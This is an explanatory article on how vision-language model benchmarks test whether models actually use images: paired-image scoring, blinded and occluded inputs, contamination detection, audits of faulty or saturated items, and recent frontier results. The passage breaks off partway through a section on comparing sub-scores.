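For each question in the 2015 dataset, a crowdworker saw the original answer and the 24 images most similar to the original. The worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needed another image of a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new image.

The pairs made the text less useful and the image more useful. A question-only model scored 48.2% when Goyal and colleagues trained and tested it on the original data, and 43.0% when they trained and tested it on the new data. A similar model that also received the image went from 54.4% to 51.6%, so the vision gap grew from 6.2 to 8.6 points.

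Guessing still worked fairly well, partly because workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of questions, often ones whose answer hardly ever varies, such as the colour of a banana. For about 9% of questions, the ten new annotators' most common answer was the same as the original. On the official test set, answering "yes" every time scored 61.2% on yes/no questions, and a question-only model scored 67.0% on them and 44.3% overall.

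VQA v2's scoring rule also left room for guessing. It marks each picture separately, so a model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair can still earn half the credit. Goyal and colleagues checked how often one model trained on the new data was right about both pictures. It managed this in only 17.7% of pairs, although its ordinary accuracy was above 50%, and it gave the same answer twice in 49.4% of pairs.

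### Paired scoring

Later benchmarks give credit only if a model answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. Guessing between two possible answers then earns credit 25% of the time, as it does under MME's accuracy+, which pairs two questions about one picture. Some benchmarks also pair the questions, so each group has two pictures, two questions and four answers. The chance of guessing all four correctly is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

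A model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero on paired images, while coin flips would score 25%. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) pointed out this zero score for the clip-art pairs. A paired score below 25% is therefore a sign of repeated answers rather than bad luck.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a benchmark of 150 image pairs. The two images in each pair look clearly different to people, but CLIP, a vision encoder used in many vision-language models, gives them nearly identical codes. The questions are about the visible difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on the pairs.

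*NaturalBench* (2024) groups its items in fours, pairing each of two photographs with each of two questions. Software found pairs of similar photographs whose captions CLIP and another model had mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions with opposite answers for the two photographs, and two people checked each answer. The English version has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups. People got all four answers right in 92.1% of groups. Without the images, GPT-3.5 scored at chance, even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers.

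The published scores also reveal how often a model repeated itself. The two pictures have opposite answers and there are only two choices, so a model that gets exactly one picture right must have given the same answer to both. Ordinary accuracy is the share of pairs with both right plus half the share with one right. For GPT-4o this gives:

one right = 2 × (81.6 − 64.4) = 34.4%

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Both pictures right | One right (same answer twice) | Neither right | All four right |
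|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 58.6 | 1.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 55.1 |

If GPT-4o had guessed at random between the two answers whenever it was unsure, it would have got exactly one picture in a pair right about twice as often as it got both wrong. The actual ratio is almost 30 to 1, so nearly all its failures came from giving the same answer for both pictures.

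A second experiment in *NaturalBench* suggests that GPT-4o did take the pictures into account in those pairs. The experiment shifted the cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each pair so that the model had to give different answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the first picture and 70% for the second, and the right answers are "yes" and "no". It says "yes" to both with a cut-off of 50%, but gets both right if the cut-off is moved to 80%. This adjustment raised GPT-4o's paired score from 65.0% to 94.0% and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Choosing at random which picture gets which answer would score 50%. So in most of the failed pairs, the picture had moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. The adjustment can't improve a model in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the second picture.

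These benchmarks are hard by design because software chose the pairs that confuse vision encoders, so their scores are a poor measure of how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. They still leave plenty of room to compare strong models. The same design works for video, and *TimeBlind* (2026) pairs short clips that look almost the same frame by frame. On its 600 groups, Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% and people scored 98.2%.

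### Simple drawings

Software can draw simple shapes to specification and change one detail at a time, which is much harder with photographs. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, used such drawings for BlindTest, a set of seven tasks loosely modelled on eye tests. They expected people to score 100%. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for chance.

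| Task | Average of the four models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 86.7 | 50.0 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 79.4 | 5.8 |
| Count nested squares | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| Count the crossings of two lines | 56.8 | 33.3 |
| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47.4 | 4.6 |
| Count overlapping circles | 39.4 | 20.0 |
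| Count overlapping pentagons | 31.0 | 20.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77.84%. GPT-4o scored 50.23%, lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it beat that model on seven established benchmarks. The programmer Willison (2024) disliked the paper's title and framing, which compared the models at worst to an intelligent blind person making educated guesses.

The results for the two circles support that objection. When the circles overlapped, GPT-4o was right at least 97% of the time. When the gap between them was 5% of a circle's diameter, it was right only 18% of the time, so it usually said they touched. Its accuracy rose to 67% at a gap of 25% and 96% at a gap of 50%. A model that ignored the picture would give the same answers at every distance, so GPT-4o was responding to the gap, but it could not reliably detect a small one. Most models also improved on other tasks when Rahmanzadehgervi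 and colleagues spread the shapes out, and some came close to 100%.

To find out where the detail got lost, the team trained simple classifiers on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models. The classifiers solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't produce the right answer from it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes errors to the encoder, because two models that use CLIP tended to fail on the kinds of detail that CLIP handled badly. Each explanation could be right for different images, since MMVP contains only pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically.

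Newer models have largely solved BlindTest. Qwen measured scores of 96.7–97.0% for three models in Qwen3.5, its 2026 family of open models, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, according to the Qwen3.5 model card. The high scores may partly reflect training on similar drawings, which software can generate in any number. The same three models scored below 45% on BabyVision, a newer set of basic visual tasks on which people score close to 100%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

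### Hiding part of the image

Another approach keeps the question and removes some of the visual input. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. The researchers first deleted image tokens, the numerical codes that the vision encoder passes to the language model. Deleting 75% of them at random lowered two models' scores by only about 3%. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't remove 75% of the visual information, because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before producing the tokens.

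They therefore also covered parts of the photographs themselves. With 75% of each picture blacked out, seven open models scored 76–81% on POPE, compared with 94–98% with the full pictures and 50–57% with no picture. Lan and colleagues consider this a small loss for so much damage. But about half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are not in the picture, and the right answer to those is still "no" however much is blacked out. A model that answered all of those correctly and found the object in 60% of the other pictures would score 80%.

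Their next experiment avoids this problem by using only questions about objects that are present. They blacked out the object's exact outline, then the whole rectangle around it. In a separate set of pictures, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still said that the object was there:

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
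|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The second column is less damning than it looks, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is good evidence of a baseball glove. Many people might answer "yes" too. Replacing the object is a fairer test because the right answer changes to "no". Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 90% of the blacked-out objects but only 35% of the replaced ones, so it must have been using that part of the picture much more than the first test suggested.

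An error rate of 35% is still high, and LLaVA-1.5's 63% is much higher. These models seem to rely heavily on the surrounding scene, though some edits may have left another object of the same kind in view. Human answers to the edited pictures would show how many of the errors are reasonable.

Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assigned to "yes" and "no". Hiding the object made models less confident in "yes" even when they still chose it. As with NaturalBench, a model can respond to a change in the image and still give the same answer.

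### The visual insensitivity gap

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures these smaller shifts directly. Software identifies the object in the question, finds it in the picture and blurs it heavily. Zhang then compares the model's probabilities for its next word before and after, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

sensitivity = sum over possible words of p × ln(p / q)

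Here *p* is a word's probability with the original picture and *q* is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the result is below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40–97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

Insensitive does not mean that nothing changed. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and the blur lowers its probability of "yes" from 90% to 80%:

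0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.037

This sample would count as insensitive even though the model's uncertainty had doubled. The highest shares also need careful interpretation. They were typically on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams, and Zhang acknowledges that blurring one region works poorly on charts. If the software blurs the wrong part of a chart, a good model should still give the same answer.

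The models did respond to larger changes. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, 41.5% were insensitive when Zhang blurred the relevant region and 42.0% when he covered it, but only 6.0% when he blurred the whole picture. The rest of the picture evidently supported the same answer in many cases, and often the right one. The model got only 10.5% wrong among the fifth of POPE samples to which it was least sensitive. On MMVP, it got 15.0% wrong among the samples to which it was least sensitive, compared with 25.0% among those to which it was most sensitive.

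Zhang argues that the fault lies in how the language model uses the encoder's output. On 83 insensitive samples, simple classifiers could distinguish blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time using that output, while the models' top answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. But a blur doesn't always call for a new answer, since a person can see that a dog is blurred and still call it a dog. The classifiers in the BlindTest study are stronger evidence for this kind of failure because they recovered the correct answers.

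The six models tended to be insensitive to image changes on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This suggests that insensitivity depends on the questions and pictures as well as the models. Some pictures contain several clues to the answer, and some answers are easy to guess.

### Replacing the image with a caption

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, removed the picture but kept a description of it. They gave eight open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, questions from nine benchmarks. In one condition, a short caption by InternVL3-14B took the picture's place. They measured what the model lost:

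caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

Zero means the caption was as useful as the picture, and a negative figure means the caption was more useful. In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the picture.

This shows that a short text can hold the information those questions require. It doesn't show that they need no vision, because InternVL3-14B had to interpret the picture to write the caption. On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph contains, average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 9.5% without the picture, but was roughly the same with the caption as with the picture, since a caption that says "three headsets" contains the answer.

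Captions work less well when the question depends on a detail or a spatial relation. One picture of coloured blocks included a small yellow cube, partly hidden behind another block. The caption described it as apparently "cylindrical or rounded". A model that had correctly identified the cube from the picture identified it as a cylinder from the caption. A low score with captions may therefore reflect a bad caption rather than a question that cannot be answered from a description in words.

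The results for MMMU differ sharply between models. Accuracies calculated from the published ratios are:

| Model | Image | Caption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 45.3 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 performed about equally well with only text. Adding the pictures raised Qwen3-VL's score by 11.5 points and lowered InternVL3.5's by 2.3. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* suggests that images can distract some models from knowledge they already have. Alternatively, InternVL3.5 may reason less fully when it receives an image. Either way, the 12.7-point difference between their ordinary scores comes from how they handle pictures.

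RealWorldQA, one of the nine benchmarks, should be left out of any comparison. The eight models averaged 5.5% on it, while Qwen's model card lists 70–85% for a different group of models. A difference this large suggests a fault in the set-up or marking.

### Comparison with blind tests

On MMMU, the eight models in the caption study averaged 46.5% accuracy with the pictures and 42.7% without them. This is consistent with the high blind scores that Brown and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

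Removing the whole picture and hiding only the object asked about lead to different conclusions about POPE. Without the pictures, all seven models tested by Lan and colleagues scored at or near chance, so that test alone would show that POPE requires vision. But when only the object was hidden, most of the models still said "yes". A model may use the picture to recognize a baseball game, then guess that there is a glove. Removing the whole picture can't expose this shortcut because it also removes the scene.

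Models may also behave differently when a picture is damaged than when it is missing. Lan and colleagues repeated some POPE questions with "unknown" as a third option. When noise made up 75% of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. With no picture, neither model ever chose it.

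## Checking test items for leaks, solved questions and wrong answers

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's answers under two conditions and assume the test items are sound. But an item's reference answer may be wrong, nearly every current model may already solve it, or a model may have been trained on it. Researchers look for such items by running many models on a benchmark and examining the questions with odd results.

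### What evaluators mean by leakage

Evaluators use "leakage" for several faults. One is a text shortcut, where the wording of a question or its options gives the answer away. A blind test, which withholds the picture, will find this. Another is an answer visible in the picture, such as a typed label on a scan that names the disease. A blind test will miss this because the model needs the picture to read the label, so the item will look like a good test of vision.

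A test item is contaminated for a model if it appeared in that model's training data. The same question can therefore be contaminated for one model and new to another, and nobody can tell which by reading it. MMStar tries to measure contamination with "multimodal leakage", the gap between two scores obtained without the images.

Wang and colleagues audited six medical datasets with 7,706 questions for images that gave away answers. GPT-5.4 picked out images that contained text, then marked those where the text revealed the answer or sharply narrowed it down. It found 65 such cases, equal to less than 1% of the questions, and only 15 could be repaired directly. Arrows, circles and other marks drawn on the images were much more common, with 4,970 cases in 13,940 images.

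To test whether such marks help, the team erased them from 200 images and ran the models again. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 3.55 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Some other models' outputs often mentioned the marks, but their accuracy fell little without them. An arrow can be acceptable if it only shows which structure the question is about, but it gives away the location when the model is supposed to find the abnormality itself.

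### Detecting contamination

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. One approach is to reword the question or reorder the options and see whether the score falls. These changes should not matter to a model that can work out the answer, but a model that has memorised "C" as the answer will go wrong when the correct option moves to A.

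A drop in score can have other causes, though. A model that tends to choose the option in one position will lose points when the options move, even if it was never trained on the test. Rewording can also remove a clue to the answer, as Wang and colleagues did deliberately when they edited options. The size of the drop alone can't show whether the model lost a clue or could no longer rely on a memorized answer.

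Some falls are just chance. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 original items correctly and 335 of the reworded versions, because it now fails 40 that it had right and gets 25 that it had wrong. The fall is 3 points, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(40 + 25) / 500 = 3.2 points

The model may therefore be clean. Even a fall just outside the margin would occur in about one clean model in 40, so an evaluator who checks dozens of models should expect a false alarm. Comparing the fall with that of a model released before the benchmark helps, provided the designers did not take their items from older public sources. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned a leaked answer well enough to recognise it in any wording.

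Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, tried to learn what a leak looks like by causing one. Their benchmark, MERA Multi, has 18 tasks in Russian that use images, audio or video. The detector works as follows:

1. Take a model and train a copy of it on the test items, which simulates a leak.
2. Make altered versions of each item by masking, removing, doubling or swapping pieces of its text.
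3. Measure the loss of both models on the original and altered versions. Loss is a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, and training on an item usually lowers it.
4. Train a detector to distinguish the leaked copy from the original model, using the differences in loss and numerical representations of the text.
5. Apply the detector to another model. It returns a probability that each item was in that model's training data.

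Chervyakov and colleagues report that the detector had an average AUC of 88.7% for images, 88.4% for video and 81.3% for audio, and they describe its rate of false alarms as rather low. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen leaked item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

If the scores of leaked and clean items follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 88.7% can catch about 80% of leaked items while wrongly flagging about 20% of clean ones. If 50 of 1,000 items were in a model's training data, the detector would flag 40 of them along with 190 clean items, so only 17% of the flagged items would be leaks. It would be far more useful for deciding whether a whole dataset had leaked, since it would flag about 800 of the 1,000 items if all of them had leaked and about 200 if none had.

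These figures come from leaks that the team created by training the copy on the test items just before checking it. A leak would probably be much harder to detect in a model that had trained on the items only once, among billions of other documents. The method also requires the model's loss, which outsiders usually can't measure for closed models.

### Private and renewed test sets

Since contamination is hard to prove afterwards, many designers try to prevent it. Chervyakov and colleagues built 11 of their 18 datasets from scratch and keep the answers to them private. Developers run their own models and upload the responses for automatic marking, and experts check the logs before a score appears on the public leaderboard. The licence forbids training on the data. These measures protect the answers better than the questions, because developers who have the questions could pay people to answer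 them and train on the results.

The team also puts a watermark on every image and video frame to help trace unauthorised use. In 24 comparisons of marked and unmarked data, the 95% interval for the change in score stayed below 1 point in 14 cases and below 4 points in all 24. For Gemma-3-12B on images, however, the interval ran from 1.2 to 3.1 points, a change as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

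Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers, so every run may expose a private test. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. This rule is hard to keep for a test that people want to use for years. According to the research group Epoch AI, Scale tested most of the models on its puzzle benchmark EnigmaEval after the benchmark's release, and marks their results with contamination warnings.

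Keeping test items private also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers. Public checking can help, as it did with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers ran a bounty programme for errors and removed the questions that people correctly reported. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, had people review each one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

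Regularly replacing questions makes models less likely to have seen them in training and keeps the test hard as models improve. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition of the exam, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. HLE-Rolling is meant for use once models reach the original exam's noise ceiling, the score above which faulty items make further gains meaningless. But someone has to write and check the new questions, the reserve eventually runs out, and scores from different editions are not comparable unless the organisers rerun the older models.

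### An audit of 18 benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues checked 23,250 existing items from 18 benchmarks before they built MMGist, whose skill profiles appeared earlier. Running all 18 benchmarks once on a single mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, takes 775 hours of GPU time, so they wanted to know how many of the items were worth running. They kept fewer than a third:

| Filter | Reason for removing an item | Removed | Left |
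|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Five models average above 50% without the image (80% for yes/no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | Twelve models average above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faults | Judge models and people find the item defective | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text-only filter, five models from different developers each answered every question eight times without the image. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. Lucky guesses matter much less here than in DatBench's blind test. If the models guessed afresh among four options each time, almost no item would have more than 50% of its answers correct, though about 10% of items would if each model repeated a single random guess eight times.

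The saturation check used 12 models, from small, cheap ones to flagships. They averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the original items, or about 11,560. The saturation filter removed only 4,954 of these because the text-only filter had already removed the other 6,600 or so. So about 70% of the questions that models could answer without the image were also ones that nearly all of them got right with it.

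The saturation filter removed 74.1% of CountBench's remaining items but none from ZeroBench, which was designed to be hard. After all three filters, Yuan and colleagues had kept 96.0% of ZeroBench but only 15.7% of MMMU. Many of the removed MMMU questions are fair questions for a student, but a model that knows the subject can answer them without the image.

Items that every model fails also need checking, because a wrong reference answer makes an item look very hard. All 12 models failed 695 of the original items. Human reviewers found defects in 27.8% of these, or about 193, which leaves roughly 500 that seem to be sound and difficult. The defects were wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, and answers that the marking software could not reliably match to the reference.

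To find defects in the other items, the team first used simple rules to flag suspicious results, such as most models agreeing on an answer other than the reference, or two answers receiving almost the same number of votes. The rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items left after the saturation filter. Five judge models assessed each flagged item, then voted again with one another's verdicts as input. If at least three agreed on a fault, human reviewers made the final decision.

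The 1,569 items removed this way are 18% of the items that had passed the first two filters. At most about 12% of them can be among the 193 defective items that no model solved. For nearly all the rest, at least one model must have given the "correct" answer, so an audit that looks only at questions every model fails will miss most of the faults.

One weakness is that the five judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, are also among the 27 models that MMGist ranks. If the judges share an error, their votes may remove a valid question that would expose it. The human review is a safeguard, although Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can disagree on borderline cases.

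### Faulty items in DatBench

DatBench's makers searched for faulty items in a larger collection. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, they describe taking every question that all 27 of their models answered incorrectly and showing it to GPT-5.2, which could discard it as faulty after checking the image and reference answer. The table gives the results for some of the datasets:

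| Dataset | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Discarded as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 17.2% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 512 | 7.2% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 342 | 4.2% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 2.5% |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 94 | 1.1% |
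| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 0.7% |
| **All datasets** | **460,325** | | **3.0%** |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the high rate for spatial questions, most of which come from MME-RealWorld, mainly to poor image resolution. But GPT-5.2 classed more of the driving items as ambiguous (2,076) or wrongly labelled (1,723) than as too low in resolution (759), with some items in more than one group.

The rate for MMMU-Pro is probably too high. GPT-5.2 had instructions to reject a question when in doubt, and it rejected 420 of the 1,730, leaving 1,310. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on the same 1,730 questions, or about 1,401 correct answers. At most 1,310 of those were on accepted questions, so Gemini must have matched the reference answer on at least 91 rejected ones. It may have guessed well on some ambiguous questions, but others were probably sound and too hard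 for DatBench's small models.

For VQA v2, by contrast, the 0.7% figure is probably too low. If the reference answer to a yes/no question is wrong, at least one of the 27 models is very likely to give the same wrong answer, and the question then never reaches the judge.

### Whether faulty items change the rankings

Checking test items may matter little to someone who only wants to know which model is best. Yuan and colleagues removed more than two thirds of the items in their pool to make MMGist, and the order of their 27 models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the full pool and MMGist is 0.98, the top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by one place or less.

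The correlation is high partly because many of the removed items had no effect on the ranking. In a simple average over items, a question that every model answers correctly raises all scores equally, so deleting it can't change the ranking. The correlation could therefore be high even if those items were useless.

Joshi and colleagues add that rankings are easy to preserve when models differ greatly in ability. Almost any set of questions will rank an 8-billion-parameter model above a 1-billion-parameter one. In their tests, random subsets of a benchmark quickly reproduced the full ranking, even though many of the questions did little to distinguish better models from worse ones. They therefore consider rank correlation a "low-bar" measure.

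MMGist's results support them. Scores on the full pool ranged from 39.7 to 77.3, which makes most of the order obvious. Four models, however, had almost the same score:

| Model | Full pool | Rank | MMGist | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 5 | 49.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6 | 6 | 54.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.6 | 7 | 50.6 | 7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 69.6 | 8 | 51.3 | 6 |

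Among these four, the rank correlation between the original and filtered orders is −0.4, so the filtered order is closer to the reverse of the original than to the original itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the most in the whole list, falling from 18th to 22nd. A buyer choosing between similarly priced models is likely to face a comparison like this one, where the choice of test items affects the ranking.

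Joshi and colleagues prefer to measure item discrimination, which is how well success on one question predicts a model's overall score. They use the point-biserial correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

M₁ is the average overall score of the models that answered the item correctly and M₀ that of the models that did not. The standard deviation of all the overall scores is *s*, and *p* is the share of models that were right. Suppose five models have overall scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, so that *s* is 14.1:

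| Item | Model scoring 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 0.87 |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 0.00 |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −0.87 |
| D | right | right | right | right | right | undefined |

For item A, M₁ is 60, M₀ is 35 and *p* is 0.6, so r = 25 / 14.1 × √0.24 = 0.87. The item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Item B doesn't, and item D is saturated. Item C makes the ranking worse, because the weaker models do better on it. A wrong reference answer could cause this, since a strong model that finds the true answer gets no credit. Joshi and colleagues suggest text shortcuts, sensitivity to prompt wording and leaked test items as other causes.

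For document questions, DatBench reports that the total discrimination of the selected items peaked before the whole dataset was included, then fell as items with negative values were added. Choosing the most discriminating items also spreads out the scores. The 27 models mostly scored between 65% and 80% on the original general questions, but ranged from about 10% to 65% on DatBench's selection.

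This measure uses the overall score as the standard of ability, so a good question about a skill that the rest of the test barely covers can look like a bad one. Selecting items by discrimination may therefore make a test narrower.

Yuan and colleagues say that their filters improved discrimination by 78%, but that figure is the rise in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average. The average fell from 62.0 to 41.7, which would raise this ratio even if the models were no further apart. The standard deviation itself rose from about 9.6 to 11.5 points, or roughly 20%. The filters also removed 69% of the items, which makes sampling error about 1.8 times as large. The main benefit of the filtering is therefore that evaluators learn more from each item, which saves computing time.

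Faulty and saturated items matter more to people who use a score to judge what a model can do. Average accuracy on expert knowledge fell from 72.9% in the full pool to 40.3% in MMGist, while accuracy on visual logic fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. The lower figures don't estimate true ability either, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately removed the questions that nearly every model could answer. Removing them would lower scores even if all of those questions were excellent. A model that scores 40.3% on the filtered items may still answer most of the questions a student would ask it.

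### Where the strongest models stand

Frontier models have little room left to improve on many older benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, scores rose from about 52% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 81% for Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4. If even a third of the questions that GPT-5.2 rejected are faulty, about 8% of the benchmark is unreliable, and a lead of a few points near the top is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

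Since October 2026, several groups have published results on tests where the best models still make plenty of errors, or where the scoring makes rare errors count for more:

| Test | Condition for credit | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | Consistent success across a family of four related prompts | 92.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| VIALS-AA | Correct in all three attempts | 64% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
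| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Every point on a marking scheme met | 55.4% | Gemini 4 Argon |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts, some with images and some with text only. One is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was saturated when it appeared. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across each family of related prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

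Kelly and colleagues interpret the fall as a lack of reliability that ordinary scores hide, but most of it follows from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each prompt right would get all four right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter rule still makes small differences in error rates easier to see. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

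VIALS-AA tests the interpretation of scientific images such as gels and plasmid digests. The testing company Artificial Analysis built it from VIALS, a benchmark by Handshake AI. Models get tools for running code and inspecting images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of the 161 tasks (64%) correctly in all three attempts, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. With so few tasks, the sampling margin on Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about 7 points, so the order of these three models is uncertain.

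The rule also gives lower scores than an ordinary test would. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks every time and about 75% at least once. It therefore solved about 12% only once or twice in three attempts, so its average on a single attempt must have been roughly 67–71%. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about as many tasks at least once but only 45% every time, which puts its single-attempt average at 55–65%. Artificial Analysis counts only consistent successes because a scientist can't rely on a result that changes between runs.

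Inspecting an image more times doesn't always lead to a better answer. One task asks for the molecular weight of a protein spot on a gel. GPT-6 Astra took six steps, enlarged the image once, and gave the right range, 40–50 kDa. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps and viewed the image 20 times, but answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests whether models can judge what a scene implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. According to the paper, *MMMU* and similar tests leave out this kind of judgement because they use images as prompts for academic problems. The benchmark has 522 open-ended questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. An answer must satisfy every point in a human-written marking scheme, so a model can't pass by picking the most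 likely option.

When Scale AI and the start-up Elorian released the test in October 2026, people scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard at 55.4%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. GPT-6 Astra did worst on questions about people's intentions and relationships, scoring 46.1% against 89.1% for people. One of the simpler questions is which way the wind is blowing a striped flag. The correct answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered from right to left in each of three attempts.

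The gap of almost 40 points between people and the best model is much too large to come from sampling error. Faulty items can't explain most of it either, since people's answers met the marking scheme 93.1% of the time. The gap may still close quickly, as scores rose from 30.5% with Claude Opus 5 to 44.6% with Opus 5.5, and from 31.2% to 46.6% between the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 versions of OpenAI's Sol models.

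## Comparing sub-scores to see whether they measure separate skills

Even a capability suite with no faulty items may measure fewer skills than it lists. MMBench reports 20 sub-scores because its designers chose 20 skills, and another team might have chosen 10 or 40. Researchers can test whether the listed skills are separate by running many models on the suite. If two sub-scores always rank the models in the same order, reporting both adds little. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the sub-scores measure at least partly different things.

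### Correlation and factor analysis

The scores in this table are invented:

| Model (invented) | Reading text | Charts | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 38 | 35 | 38 |
| C | 60 | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| D | 70 | 61 | 45 | 41 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 50 | 52 |

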